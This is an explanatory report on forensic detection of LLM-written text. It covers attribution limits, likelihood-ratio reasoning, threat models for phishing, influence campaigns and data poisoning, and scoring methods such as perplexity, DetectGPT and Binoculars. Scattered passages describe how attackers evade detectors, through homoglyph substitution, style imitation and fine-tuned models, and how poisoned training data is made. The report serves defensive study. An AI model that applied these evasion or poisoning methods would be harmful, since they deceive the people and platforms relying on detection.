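# Detecting LLM-generated text as a forensic and security problem: attribution, disinformation and social engineering

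## What a forensic examination of a suspect text tries to establish

A forensic examination of a suspect text uses the text and the records around it to try to establish whether a large language model wrote it, which model that was, who wanted it written, and why. A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from an enormous body of writing how to continue a text; ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on one. Fraud investigators, the staff who police online platforms, corporate security teams and, increasingly, lawyers examine phishing emails, propaganda posts, fake reviews and court filings for this purpose. They use programs developed by computer science researchers to score a text for signs of machine authorship, and they take their rules of inference from forensic science, where practitioners have argued for decades about what an expert may conclude from a trace.

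### A suspect email and the questions it raises

On 6 October 2026, Russ Poldrack, who had written a book on statistics, received an admiring email from a Gmail account in the name of David Epstein, a best-selling nonfiction author. Poldrack (2026) describes the exchange in *Digging into an AI-enabled author scam*. The greeting, "Hi, Poldrack", was slightly off, but the message made sense and Poldrack answered it in earnest. By the third message, the prose sounded very much like a model's. Epstein's office then confirmed that Epstein had not sent the emails and that numerous other authors had reported similar ones.

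Poldrack also showed the exchange to Claude, which listed the suspicious features. The greeting looked like a template filling in a name field, and the praise read like the back cover of the book. Every reply began with flattery, then restated Poldrack's own points in order, then asked a single open question. A real Epstein would probably have written from an address on his own domain. Claude added that none of this was proof, and that a model could have been running the impersonation by itself or a person could have been using a model to write everything.

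These features are evidence for different things. The Gmail address is evidence of impersonation, whether a person or a model wrote the message. A badly filled name field points to a template, which spammers used long before they had language models. Writer Beware's *If a Famous Author Calls, Hang Up*, an account of the same kind of fraud, reproduces a more obvious error in a September 2025 email from "Stephen King", which praised "your book [Book]" and left the other slots unfilled. That email shows mass production, but a person could have written the template. Only the repeated structure of the replies is much evidence that a model generated them, and none of the features identifies a particular model or account holder.

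The prose also did not show what the sender wanted. Two days into the correspondence, Poldrack still did not know and had to ask. Victoria Strauss of Writer Beware traced a related scheme to its end. In that scheme, the famous author recommends a literary agent, the agent recommends an "alpha reader", and the alpha reader sends a bill. Posing as a novice, Strauss approached the alpha reader and in November 2025 received a request for $790. The style of the messages had not revealed the scheme's purpose or pointed to its operator. The request showed the purpose, and the email address for the payment led to an e-commerce website based in Nigeria. The website is a lead to the operator but does not identify a culprit.

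### Detection, attribution and characterisation

*A Survey of AI-generated Text Forensic Systems* (Kumarage, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) introduced the usual division of forensic examination into three classification problems. *Detection* labels a text as human or AI. *Attribution* assigns it to one of k known generators. *Characterisation* labels its intent as malicious or non-malicious.

A detector's "AI" label covers every model. An attribution system chooses among the k models its makers included, so if the true source is not one of them, a simple version will still name one of the k. For human authors, Huang, Chen and Shu (2024), in *Authorship Attribution in the Era of LLMs*, distinguish closed problems, where the true author is guaranteed to be among the candidates, from open ones, where there is no such guarantee. Real cases are nearly always open. Attribution can also go wrong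 when models share an ancestor. Alpaca and Vicuna, for instance, are both adaptations of Meta's Llama, and Kumarage and colleagues warn that such variants inherit the base model's writing signature. An examiner may then blame the wrong product and damage its developer's reputation.

Identifying the model does not establish who used it, since anyone with access could have produced the text. The three-part scheme does not cover this question, because "attribution" in it means only the source model. Investigators therefore need a separate term, operator attribution, for deciding which person or organisation caused the text to be written and sent. Kumarage and colleagues suggest that the model's family can help investigators infer the budget and expertise behind a campaign. This seems to be weak evidence, as a well-funded group can also use a free model.

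The survey identifies the inability to reveal malicious intent as the main limitation of detection and attribution, and describes direct classification of intent as ambitious for now. As substitutes, it reviews methods for checking whether generated text is factually consistent and for detecting AI-written misinformation. Neither measures intent directly, since an honest writer can pass on a model's mistake. A fraudster can also write nothing but true sentences, and hardly anything in the first "Epstein" email needed to be false except the name.

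Many texts also have no single author. Huang and colleagues list four problems, one more than Kumarage and colleagues, and the hardest of the four is text that a person and a model wrote together, here called mixed text. How common it looks depends on how machine-generated text is defined. In *Machine Generated Text*, Crothers, Japkowicz and Viktor (2022) include any natural-language text that a machine "produced, modified, or extended", so a letter counts even if its author only asked a chatbot to fix the grammar. In this report, LLM-generated text means text that a model produced wholly or mainly. Unless an examiner chooses a definition before running a test, it will be unclear what the result means.

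### How a model writes, and why it may leave a trace

An LLM produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given everything written so far, the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. The software draws one of them at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the procedure. The probability of a whole text of n tokens is the product of the steps:

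p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it.

After the words "I really enjoyed your", a model might give "book" a probability of 60%, "work" 25%, "chapter" 10% and "audacity" 5%. Crothers and colleagues describe two ways that whoever runs the model can change how the next token is drawn. One is *temperature*, a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5, "book" rises to about 83% and "audacity" falls below 1%, while a temperature above 1 lowers "book" and raises "audacity". The other is *truncation*, which discards unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k truncation keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches a chosen share. If that share is 90%, "book", "work" and "chapter" are kept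 and "audacity" is discarded.

People sometimes write unlikely words such as "audacity", which truncation can keep out of a model's text by excluding the least probable tokens at each step. One such word gives an examiner almost no evidence, but over several hundred tokens a shortage of unlikely words becomes measurable. This is the simplest form of the statistical trace. Text generated without truncation can also be detected. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) introduced Grover, a model built to write news articles, and used it to study this problem. Because a model's probabilities are imperfect and each token it draws becomes context for the next, freely sampled text drifts further from normal writing as it gets longer. Truncation limits this drift but leaves detectable patterns of its own, and the study found that a good classifier could pick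 up either one.

Researchers disagree about how long such traces will last. Kumarage and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Sadasivan and others that even the best possible detector does little better than guessing against a model that imitates human writing well enough. Huang and colleagues pair that result with an argument by Chakraborty and others that detection is nearly always feasible given enough samples. Both claims can hold if each text carries only a little evidence. A detector might then fail on a single email but have a chance with a thousand posts from one network, provided that the posts really do share a source.

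People cannot reliably identify generated text by reading it closely. In studies that Huang and colleagues review, untrained readers identified text by GPT-3, a model released in 2020, no better than chance, and experienced academics scored about 50% on generated academic prose.

### Five numbers

A detector gives each text a score and flags those above a threshold. Suppose that a security team runs one over 10,000 incoming emails, with these invented results:

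| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model wrote it | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| A person wrote it | 98 | 9,702 | 9,800 |

The *base rate* is the share of texts in the material that are generated, here 200 of 10,000, or 2%. The *true positive rate* is the share of generated texts that the detector flags, here 180 of 200, or 90%. The *false positive rate* is the share of human-written texts that it flags, here 98 of 9,800, or 1%. *Precision* is the share of flagged texts that are generated, here 180 of 278, or 65%.

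A detector that wrongly flags one human email in a hundred can be wrong about more than a third of the emails it flags when the base rate is low, meaning that models wrote few of the emails it checks. If models had written half of the emails, the same error rates would give a precision of 99%.

Published accuracy figures don't show the effect of base rates, because researchers usually test on balanced material. Zellers and colleagues' best detector reached 92% accuracy on a set in which Grover had written half of the articles. If it were also 92% accurate on both human and machine text in an inbox where 2% of messages were machine-generated, about 19% of the messages it flagged would be machine-generated.

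The fifth number is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under a stated alternative. In the table, a flag has a probability of 90% if a model wrote the email and 1% if a person did, so the ratio is 90. Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after a flag. The odds that a model wrote a given email were 200 to 9,800, or 1 to 49, so a flag raises them to 90 to 49, which is the same 65% probability as before. The ratio depends on the detector and the stated alternative, while the starting odds depend on the case.

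### Two hypotheses instead of a verdict

That separation is the main reason why forensic scientists prefer not to announce that a text "is AI". An examiner who has tested the detector can give the multiplier, but the starting odds depend on everything else, including what the suspect says, who had access to the account, and whether other recipients got the same message. The examiner never sees much of this evidence, and in a trial the judge or jury weighs it. The most common error, which lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy, is to confuse "this score is 90 times more probable if a model wrote the text" with "it is 90 times more probable that a model wrote the text". In the inbox example above, the second statement would mean near certainty, but the actual probability is 65%.

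Under the Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), guidance for England and Wales, an expert who wants to say how strong the evidence is must take two mutually exclusive propositions, typically the prosecution's and the defence's, and compare the probability of the observations under each. According to the Netherlands Forensic Institute's *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015), the institute had applied this approach throughout since 2010, and a European network of nearly sixty laboratories was working towards it in 2015.

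The likelihood ratio depends on which alternative the examiner names. If the suspect is a person writing formal English as a second language, and the detector flags 10% of such writers instead of 1%, the same score gives a likelihood ratio of 9 instead of 90. Mikros (2025), in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*, describes a 2023 test in which seven detectors mislabelled a large proportion of English essays by Chinese students but rarely erred on native speakers' writing.

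The Forensic Science Regulator also separates investigative opinions, which offer explanations for what the examiner found, from evaluative opinions, which assess how far the finding supports one proposition over another. Claude's list for Poldrack was investigative. It helped in deciding what to do next but included no measure of its strength as evidence.

The guidance also distinguishes three levels of issue, which fit the questions about a suspect text fairly well. Source-level issues concern where a trace came from, such as whether a particular model produced an email. Activity-level issues concern what somebody did, such as whether a particular person had the email written and sent it. Offence-level issues concern whether the conduct was a crime, such as fraud. That is for the court to decide, and the guidance tells experts not to pronounce on elements such as dishonesty. A characterisation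 system that labels a text "malicious" comes close to pronouncing on such an element.

One criticism of the likelihood ratio, made by Lund and Iyer (2022) in *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication*, is that many texts explain how experts should arrive at one, but few address what a judge or juror should do with it. The objection is fair, but it concerns how to communicate the ratio, and an examiner's verdict alone would give the court less information.

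### From GPT-2 to the courtroom

Machine-generated text has been treated as a security problem for about as long as it has been convincing. In February 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* introduced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), and explained why the company was withholding the full version. OpenAI feared that it would be used for misleading news articles, impersonation, faked social media posts, and automated spam and phishing. In May, the company released a mid-sized version and a large collection of GPT-2's output, partly so that others could study detection. It released the full model nine months after the announcement.

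Zellers and colleagues built Grover, a model that generates fake news, to study how to detect such text. They borrowed *threat modelling* from computer security, the practice of setting out who an attacker is, what they can do and what they want before choosing a defence. They described a game in which an adversary needs fake stories that convince both readers and a verifier. The verifier has unlimited real news but few samples from any one adversary. When Grover rewrote human propaganda, readers' average rating of its trustworthiness rose from 2.19 to 2.42 out of 3. With 5,000 of Grover's articles to learn from, the best existing detectors reached 73% accuracy, while a detector built from Grover itself reached 92%. Zellers and colleagues concluded that the best defence against a generator was the generator itself, but this is encouraging only for a defender who knows which generator the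 adversary used and can obtain it.

Crothers and colleagues looked beyond fake news in a survey of attacks, first released in 2022 and revised after ChatGPT came out. For each attack, they ask which system is at risk, what can go wrong, what to do about it and whether that response was good enough. They treat text detection as one of several defences, and sometimes a weaker one than the others. For example, a phisher can vary an email's wording endlessly but may still have to include the same link, so checking for the link may work better than analysing the text.

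The word "forensic" became prominent with the 2024 survey by Kumarage and colleagues, although the systems it covers are classifiers evaluated by accuracy scores. Forensic linguists came to the problem from authorship cases, having long testified about who wrote ransom notes or threatening letters. In December 2025 Mikros argued that machine involvement now belongs among the competing hypotheses in any authorship case. An examiner asking whether X wrote a text has to consider that X may have written it with a model's help, or that somebody else may have used a model to imitate X.

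### Why this is harder than checking an essay

Most people know AI detection from schools and universities, where a teacher with a suspect essay has a fair length of text, a known writer, probably some of that writer's earlier work, and a short list of likely chatbots. Students do try to evade detectors, but a fraud ring or a state propaganda office can test its text against them repeatedly and change whatever gets caught. Small changes can be enough. Mikros cites an experiment in which replacing letters with near-identical characters from other alphabets reduced seven detectors' average correlation with the truth from moderate (0.64, where 1 is perfect) to none (−0.01).

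The attacker also picks the model, and may have altered it privately. A watermark, a hidden pattern that a provider builds into its model's output, requires the provider's cooperation, which Kumarage and colleagues note is often missing when someone deploys a model maliciously. The texts are short too, and Huang and colleagues describe social media posts as unreliable material even for telling human authors apart.

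A US federal judge deciding whether to admit expert evidence considers, among other things, whether the method has a known error rate and accepted standards. Mikros doubts that current detectors meet these criteria. That doubt rests partly on tests of tools from 2023. A newer detector might do better, but someone would have to show this on comparable texts.

Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Uses Pangram AI Detector Against Defense Attorneys* (2026) relays a report by the news site 404 Media about an illegal-voting case in Texas. Government lawyers ran the defence's filings through Pangram, a commercial detector, and told the court that the case had become "defense by ChatGPT". Some of those filings had already disclosed that an AI tool helped prepare portions of them, and a defence lawyer said he and his co-counsel had turned to such tools under time pressure after a medical emergency. He contested the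 government's label, which is a claim about how much of the defence AI had supplied. A detector result that only flags text as AI cannot settle that dispute, because it doesn't measure the extent of AI's contribution.

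## Who uses generated text to deceive, and where detection helps

Whether a detector is worth running depends on what an attacker wants and what else might expose the attack. Security teams work this out in a threat model. Crothers and colleagues examine each attack using four questions from Adam Shostack, a threat-modeling specialist: what are we working on, what can go wrong, what are we going to do about it, and did we do a good job?

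### Four questions before choosing a tool

Suppose a firm pays its suppliers by bank transfer. The answer to the first question should be narrow. "The way we change a supplier's bank details" is better than "our email" because it names a process that someone can attack and a manager can fix. Someone could pose as a supplier and ask for future payments to go to a new account. The attacker needs a real supplier's name, a plausible letter and a bank account, and the money from one success may cover the cost of months of failed attempts.

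Suppose the firm receives 8,000 outside emails a month, honest senders draft 20% of theirs with a model, and one email is the fraud. A perfect detector would still flag about 1,600 honest emails, and it would miss the fraud if a person had written it. A clerk who phones the supplier on the number already on file will catch the fraud whether a person or a model wrote it. To answer the fourth question, the firm can send its clerks a staged request and see whether they make the call.

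Authorship matters on a government website that collects public comments, because officials may treat the comments as a sample of opinion. Crothers and colleagues describe a researcher whose GPT-2 bot wrote 55.3% of the comments on one such federal site before the researcher withdrew them. A detector might have helped, but the site also had no CAPTCHA, a puzzle used to check that visitors are human, and adding one would have been the obvious first step.

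### The main kinds of attack

The table follows Crothers and colleagues' taxonomy of attacks that use text to deceive a person or a system. The lengths, numbers and costs are typical cases, and an organisation building a threat model would replace them with its own figures.

| Attack | Attacker's means | Usual texts | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Competing signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
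| Phishing and scams | A model, a list of targets, and a link or bank account | A paragraph or two; thousands in bulk, a handful in a targeted fraud | A real customer or supplier gets no answer | A stolen password or payment | Link, sender's domain, payment details |
| Messages from hijacked accounts | A stolen account and its old messages | A few lines to each contact | Software blocks private messages between friends | Each victim's account infects others | Unusual login, link or attached file |
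| Poisoned training data | Access to a dataset, or to public pages that its builders collect | Hundreds or thousands of records of any length | The builders discard good data | A model learns a flaw that the attacker chose | Log of who changed the data, clusters of similar records |
| Political influence | Fake accounts, paid staff, automation tools | Many short comments, some articles | A platform silences a real speaker | Readers see a false consensus | Account age, shared phone numbers or IP addresses, timing |
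| Commercial influence | Fake or rented reviewer accounts | A few sentences, many times over | An honest customer loses a review | Buyers rely on invented experience | Purchase history, account age, username patterns |
| Spam and mass submissions | A script that posts automatically | Thousands of comments or applications | A real person loses a say or a job | Staff cannot find the real submissions | CAPTCHA results, IP address, posting rate |

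An IP address is the number that identifies a device's connection to the internet. Many accounts posting from one address may be run by the same operator, or they may belong to different people at the same office or university.

Hijacked accounts are probably the worst place to rely on a detector. The messages are short, and a model given the victim's old messages can imitate their style and mention real events. Scanning private messages also invades people's privacy. Crothers and colleagues suggest running the detector on the recipient's own device and warning only after several suspicious messages. That would limit the intrusion, but a worm, an attack that spreads itself from one account to the next, may need only one message to succeed.

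Data poisoning gives a detector more text to work with. Crothers and colleagues cite research that used GPT-2 to write fake cyber-threat reports intended to corrupt systems that learn from such reports. Screening out generated text before training might remove the fake reports, but it would also remove a lot of harmless text if the dataset came from the open web.

Detectors used against political influence campaigns can wrongly flag the people those campaigns are drowning out. Crothers and colleagues point to earlier work in which a classifier trained on past influence operations was prone to flag political writing by non-native English speakers. They also note that a third of working-age internet users had used an online translator in the previous week. Machine-translated text can still express the opinion of the person who wrote the original. But waiting for users to report fakes instead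 is a poor defence, because in one experiment LinkedIn users accepted 79% to 85% of connection requests from fabricated profiles with generated photos and GPT-2 text.

The taxonomy also covers passing off a model's work as one's own in scientific papers, coursework and job applications, a category the table omits. In these cases, having a model write the text can itself be the wrong, and a detector tests for that directly. In every row of the table, the wrong is something else, such as a theft, a false identity or a rigged count.

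### What the attacker's choice of model leaves behind

Attackers also differ in how they produce their text, and this affects where an investigator should look.

A *hosted model* runs on a provider's computers, as ChatGPT does. The provider may hold the prompts, output, account details and payment records, which is why OpenAI can investigate accounts. An outsider with only the finished text has none of this information. Some attackers may use an intermediary such as Jasper, a writing assistant that Crothers and colleagues describe as running on GPT-3. The intermediary and the model's provider may then each hold part of the record.

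An *open-weight model* is one whose parameters anyone can download. An attacker who runs one at home leaves no prompts with a provider and perhaps no watermark in the text, as Cao (2025) notes in *A Practical Synthesis of Detecting AI-Generated Textual, Visual, and Audio Content*. The useful records are on the attacker's own machine. But many people rent the computing instead, and a rental company has customer records and invoices. *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026) says that rented services and open-weight models have both made these tools much more accessible. Open weights also help the examiner, who can download the same model and build a detector from it, as Zellers and colleagues did with Grover.

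*A fine-tuned model* has been trained further on texts the attacker chose. The best-known example is GPT-4chan, a version of the open model GPT-J that was trained on posts from 4chan's politics board and then used to post there. At its peak, it produced roughly 10% of the board's activity over 24 hours. Such a model imitates the writing of the people it targets, so looking for typical chatbot style is little help in detecting it. The training set and the altered model file are strong evidence if investigators find them, but an attacker has no reason to publish either.

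When a person edits a generated draft, the result is mixed text, whichever model wrote the draft. The best evidence of how it was written is then the document's version history or a chat log on the writer's device, which show much more than the finished text. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) warn in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* that when their detector labels an article "mixed", they cannot infer what part the model played in writing it.

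Attackers can make generated text harder to detect without knowing how to train a model or doing much editing. Epoch AI tested detectors on 495 human passages of roughly 500 words and on generated passages. The detectors almost always caught text from a basic prompt, but they missed a substantial share of the text in which the model had imitated a style, especially in scientific writing. False alarms were rare, and all of them came from one product, Originality.ai. A flag from a detector like these is therefore fairly good evidence that text was generated, at least for passages of that length, but the absence of a flag is only weak evidence that a careful attacker didn't generate it.

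### Honest writers use models too

Even if the examiner shows that a model wrote the text, this may prove very little, because honest people now write with models all the time. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 mostly support this objection.

*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimated how much of the text in large collections was written or substantially modified by a language model. By the third quarter of 2024, the estimates were up to 24% for corporate press releases and nearly 14% for United Nations press releases. For complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the figure was about 18%. Such text isn't necessarily deceptive, since a customer who uses a chatbot to help write a complaint about a bank may well have a genuine complaint.

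Journalists also use models without disclosing it. Russell and colleagues, some of whom work for the detection company Pangram, ran its detector over 186,000 articles that American newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. It labelled about 9% as wholly or partly generated. In *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*, it flagged 4.5% of opinion pieces and 0.7% of news articles, and the contributors whose work it flagged included senators, chief executives and Nobel laureates. The researchers checked 200 flagged articles by hand, and only seven disclosed any use of AI. Failing to disclose AI use is common here too, so it is poor evidence that a writer intends to deceive.

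Estimates of how much of the web contains AI text depend heavily on method. In a Pew Research Center study, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found significant signs of AI authorship in 10% of English-language pages collected in July 2026, and in over a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release. The second figure is based only on the 10% to 15% of pages for which Pew could find a publication date in the code. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, used the same web archive but included all languages, excluded very short pages and corrected for detector errors. They estimated that 24% of pages in August 2026 contained generated or AI-edited text, and 33% of English-only pages. These differences in method probably explain much of the wide gap between the two studies' estimates.

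Both teams found far less generated text on government sites than on commercial ones. Visokay and colleagues put the share at 5.8% for .gov and 29.5% for .com. They also grouped sites into six tiers by the number and importance of incoming links. The share was highest, at 27.5%, in the least connected tier, which holds small businesses, local organisations and personal pages. Some of those sites may be fraudulent, but it would be odd to suspect a quarter of them just because they use generated text.

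Social media figures come mainly from companies that sell detectors. Cui (2026), in *Scrolling through ghosts*, reports that GPTZero's browser extension flagged 18% of the posts it scanned between July and October 2026. The share was 42% on LinkedIn, 25% on Facebook, 13% on X and about 5% on Reddit and YouTube. LinkedIn's share had been about 30% in March, according to the Bloomberg story in Deccan Chronicle, *AI Writes Almost Half of LinkedIn Posts Despite Slop Crackdown* (2026). The scanned posts are not a random sample, because they are the ones that users of the extension happened to see.

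*More than four in five LinkedIn posts now likely AI-generated* (AdNews, 2026) reports a study by another vendor, Originality.ai, which classified 81% of 5,000 LinkedIn posts of at least 100 words as likely AI. Pangram's own analysis, *AI Content Is Everywhere on Social Media, Especially LinkedIn* (Spero, 2026), put the share at just over 40% for posts above 250 words. The first estimate is nearly twice the second, so an investigator who cites a base rate for LinkedIn should name the detector and sample behind it. Even by the lower figures, generated text is routine on LinkedIn, which offers users a button that helps them write with AI. Spero says that AI also generated a LinkedIn executive's announcement that the site would push AI-generated posts down the feed.

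To use generation as evidence of fraud, an examiner needs a likelihood ratio, which is the share of fraudulent messages that a model wrote divided by the share of honest messages that a model wrote. According to ITdaily's *AI generates half of all spam in your inbox*, researchers from Columbia, Chicago and the security company Barracuda estimated that in April 2025 models wrote 51% of spam but 14% of business email compromise, in which the attacker usually targets a particular employee and often asks for money. If models wrote 24% of honest business email, the same share as for press releases, the ratio would be about 2 for spam and about 0.6 for business email compromise. On those figures, learning that a model wrote a message would make business email compromise slightly less likely.

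That calculation is rough because it uses press releases as a stand-in for ordinary email and combines figures from different methods and dates. A closer comparison is hard to find. Exclaimer (2026), an email signature software company, reports from a survey that 65% of US adults use AI in some of their communications, but this counts people rather than messages. Still, it seems clear enough that the ratio falls as honest use grows, so a detector can become less useful for recognising fraud even as it becomes more accurate at recognising generated text.

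### When authorship still helps

Despite this objection, knowing who or what wrote a text can still help investigators, because they usually suspect something more specific than malice, and authorship can bear on that suspicion.

An investigator may suspect that an email's sender is not the person named. The usefulness of detection then depends on how often that person writes with a model. Suppose that a finance director drafts 2% of her emails with a model, and that people who impersonate her use one half of the time. A reliable finding that a model wrote the email is then 25 times more probable if it came from an impostor than if it came from her. If she also drafts half of her emails with a model, the finding is equally probable either way and doesn't help identify the sender. The investigator should therefore ask her how often she uses a model before buying a detector.

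Generated text does not in general suggest that the person posting it is using a false name. Spero found AI use highest on LinkedIn, where people mostly post under their own names and in a professional role, and much lower on more casual and anonymous platforms.

Sometimes part of a writer's claim is that they wrote the text themselves. Visokay and colleagues report that in October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing placed its winning story under review, days after the award, because a journalist had written that a commercial detector flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated. Authorship is central in this case, so a false alarm would be serious. The story's author denies using AI, and nobody had reached a conclusive finding when Visokay and colleagues wrote.

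An investigator may also suspect that many accounts have one operator. If a detector flags 13% of posts on X, then among 40 unrelated accounts with one post each, it should flag about five. If it flags 35, the explanation could be a shared operator, but it could also be a public relations campaign or a group of people who all rely on the same writing tool. Generated text is too common to tie accounts together firmly on its own. An odd phrase or a copied error that recurs across the accounts is stronger evidence, and so is a shared phone number.

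Grouping texts helps a detector when there is a reason to group them other than that they look generated. Crothers and colleagues propose joining many comments from one user or one range of IP addresses into a longer sample, since detectors do better on longer texts. If an investigator groups texts because they all look generated, running a detector on the group adds no independent evidence.

Finally, generated text alone does not show that a program posted it, because a person can paste in a chatbot's answer. Long, relevant and varied replies posted faster than anyone could type are better evidence of automation, because the text and timing together rule out both copying a template and typing by hand. Some bots also post messages that reveal they are bots, and *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* describes an earlier dataset of Twitter bots whose creators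 found them through such messages. This method catches careless operators, but a bot built to imitate a real user, as in the same paper, by giving a model that user's persona and past messages may never post such a message.

### Two predictions, three years on

In the survey's 2023 version, Crothers and colleagues predicted that propagandists would get more from generated comments than from generated articles. They argued that people often share an article without reading it and one article can spread widely, so a thousand more add little. Every fake news site also needs a domain and hosting. Comments cost less, and enough of them can make a fringe view look popular.

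Operators still use articles as well as short replies. OpenAI's investigations of banned accounts have found both, and the Russian operation Storm-1516 has made heavy use of fake news sites. Platform data also do not show more generated text in short replies. Spero reports that 98.1% of the Reddit replies Pangram scanned were human, while 11.6% of top-level posts were AI-generated. On X, the detector labelled 9% of items between 50 and 250 words as fully generated, compared with 29% of longer ones, according to Pangram figures reproduced by The Decoder.

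The question about comments remains open, because these numbers cover ordinary users as well as propagandists, and Pangram doesn't scan texts of 50 words or fewer. La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025), in *Machines in the Crowd?*, found very little generated text in Reddit's discussion forums between 2022 and 2024, with a monthly peak of 1.28% in the politics forum. But to limit false alarms, they tested only comments of at least 250 tokens, or 9 million of the 38 million they had collected. Both studies would have missed a propagandist who posted one-line replies. The prediction is about texts like these, which detectors judge least accurately.

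They also predicted that the *payload*, the part of a message that does the damage, such as a link to a fake bank site, might remain a stable signal even as the wording varied. Kaseya's *Email Security at an Inflection Point* suggests that payloads have become harder to recognise. The company, which sells security software, says attackers have moved from suspicious domains to trusted cloud services. A filter cannot simply block a well-known file-sharing site, but it can still inspect the file or page behind the link.

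A scammer may also hold back the payload until a later message. In the fake-author scheme that Victoria Strauss traced, the bill came only after two introductions, so a filter that checked only the opening message would have missed the payment address.

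## How detectors score a text

A post-hoc detector scores a finished text using only the text itself. Most published methods compute the score from the probabilities a language model assigns to the text's tokens. Others learn to score from labelled examples, and one has a model rewrite the text and derives the score from the result. These methods fail in different ways, so an examiner needs to know which kind of detector produced a score before deciding how much weight to give it.

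### Average log-probability and perplexity

For the oldest of these scores, the examiner chooses a language model to act as the scorer. It is usually an open-weight model, because the method needs a probability for every token, and it need not be the model under suspicion. Software takes the logarithm of each token's probability, given the tokens before it, and averages the results:

average log-probability = [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)] ÷ n

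*Perplexity* is the exponential of the negative of this average. A perplexity of 6 means the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as the roll of a six-sided die. Low perplexity is evidence of machine authorship, partly because truncation and low temperatures keep unlikely words out of a model's text. A variant called *log-rank* uses each token's rank in the scorer's list of candidates instead of its probability.

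In the earlier example, the model gives "book" a probability of 60% and "audacity" 5% after "I really enjoyed your". Suppose the email later names the sender's daughter, and the model gives each of twenty names 5%. An email with "book" and "Anna" has log-probabilities of −0.51 and −3.00 at these two points, so the average is −1.75 and the perplexity is 5.8. With "audacity" and "Anna", the average is −3.00 and the perplexity is 20. The email with "book" correctly looks more like a model's work, but the name raised its perplexity from 1.7 for "book" alone to 5.8, even though the name is no evidence of whether a person or a model wrote the email.

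A prompt can make unusual words predictable to the model that writes them, but a detector has to score the text without the prompt. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) call this the capybara problem in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*. They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist, and the result had a higher perplexity than the average human text. Genre also affects perplexity, since the next word of a poem is harder to predict than the next word of a chemistry textbook, whether a person or a model wrote them.

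### Probability curvature

DetectGPT, which Mitchell and colleagues published in 2023, deals with this by comparing a text with altered versions of itself. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, describe the procedure before replacing it with a cheaper one. A second model makes about a hundred copies of the text, changing around 15% of the tokens in each. The scorer then gives a log-probability to the original and to every copy:

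d = log p(original) − average log p(altered copies)

DetectGPT makes many slightly altered copies of a text and subtracts their average log probability from that of the original to get a score, d. A model's own output tends to sit near a peak of probability, so most changes make it less probable and d is positive. Changes to human writing can raise or lower the probability, which leaves d near zero. Scoring so many copies is slow. Five test runs took DetectGPT about 22 hours, while Fast-DetectGPT did the same work in four minutes.

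Fast-DetectGPT makes no copies. It leaves the text as it stands and compares each token with the others that the model could have put in the same place:

score = (log p(x) − μ) ÷ σ

Here log p(x) is the total log-probability of the text, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation that total would have if the model drew a random token at every position. In the email, μ is −1.03 for the first choice plus −3.00 for the name, or −4.03. The names are all equally probable, so they add nothing to σ, which is 0.74. "Book" and "Anna" total −3.51 and score (−3.51 + 4.03) ÷ 0.74 = 0.70. "Audacity" and "Anna" total −5.99 and score −2.65. The name doesn't affect either score because it adds −3.00 to both log p(x) and μ.

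In Bao and colleagues' experiments, human passages scored around 0 and machine passages around 3, and the method detected 80% of ChatGPT's text at a false positive rate of 1%. These results date from 2023 and apply to models of that time. The score also requires the model's full list of probabilities, but some proprietary models show only part of it. *Glimpse* (2024) addresses this by estimating the missing part.

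### The ratio of two models' perplexities

Hans and colleagues' detector, Binoculars, corrects for context by division. It uses two closely related models that split text into tokens in the same way. A token's *surprisal* is its log-probability with the sign reversed, and the first model supplies every surprisal in the formula:

score = average surprisal of the actual tokens ÷ average surprisal of the second model's predictions

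The numerator is the logarithm of the perplexity. The denominator, the log *cross-perplexity*, estimates how unpredictable a machine's text would have been at the same points. Suppose that the second model gives "book" 50%, "work" 30%, "chapter" 15% and "audacity" 5%, and gives the names the same probabilities as the first model does. The denominator is then 2.08. The email with "book" scores 1.75 ÷ 2.08 = 0.84, and the one with "audacity" scores 3.00 ÷ 2.08 = 1.44. Binoculars flags texts that score below 0.901, so it would flag the email with "book", although two words are too few for a proper test. The capybara passage scored 0.73, so Binoculars correctly flagged it, which DetectGPT had failed to do.

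A low score means that a similar language model could easily have produced the text. Famous human texts that the models have memorised also score low, so Binoculars can mistake them for generated ones.

In 2024 Binoculars caught over 90% of ChatGPT's text at a false positive rate of 0.01%. A year later it did much worse at PAN, an annual competition in which research teams run their detectors on the same hidden texts. *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task* (Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a version of Binoculars built on newer models flagged 26% of human texts and missed 17% of generated ones. Some of the difference comes from the threshold, which the organisers had tuned for overall accuracy instead of a low false positive rate. But if the detector had performed as well as it did in 2024, it would have missed fewer generated texts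 at such a loose threshold.

### What the average hides

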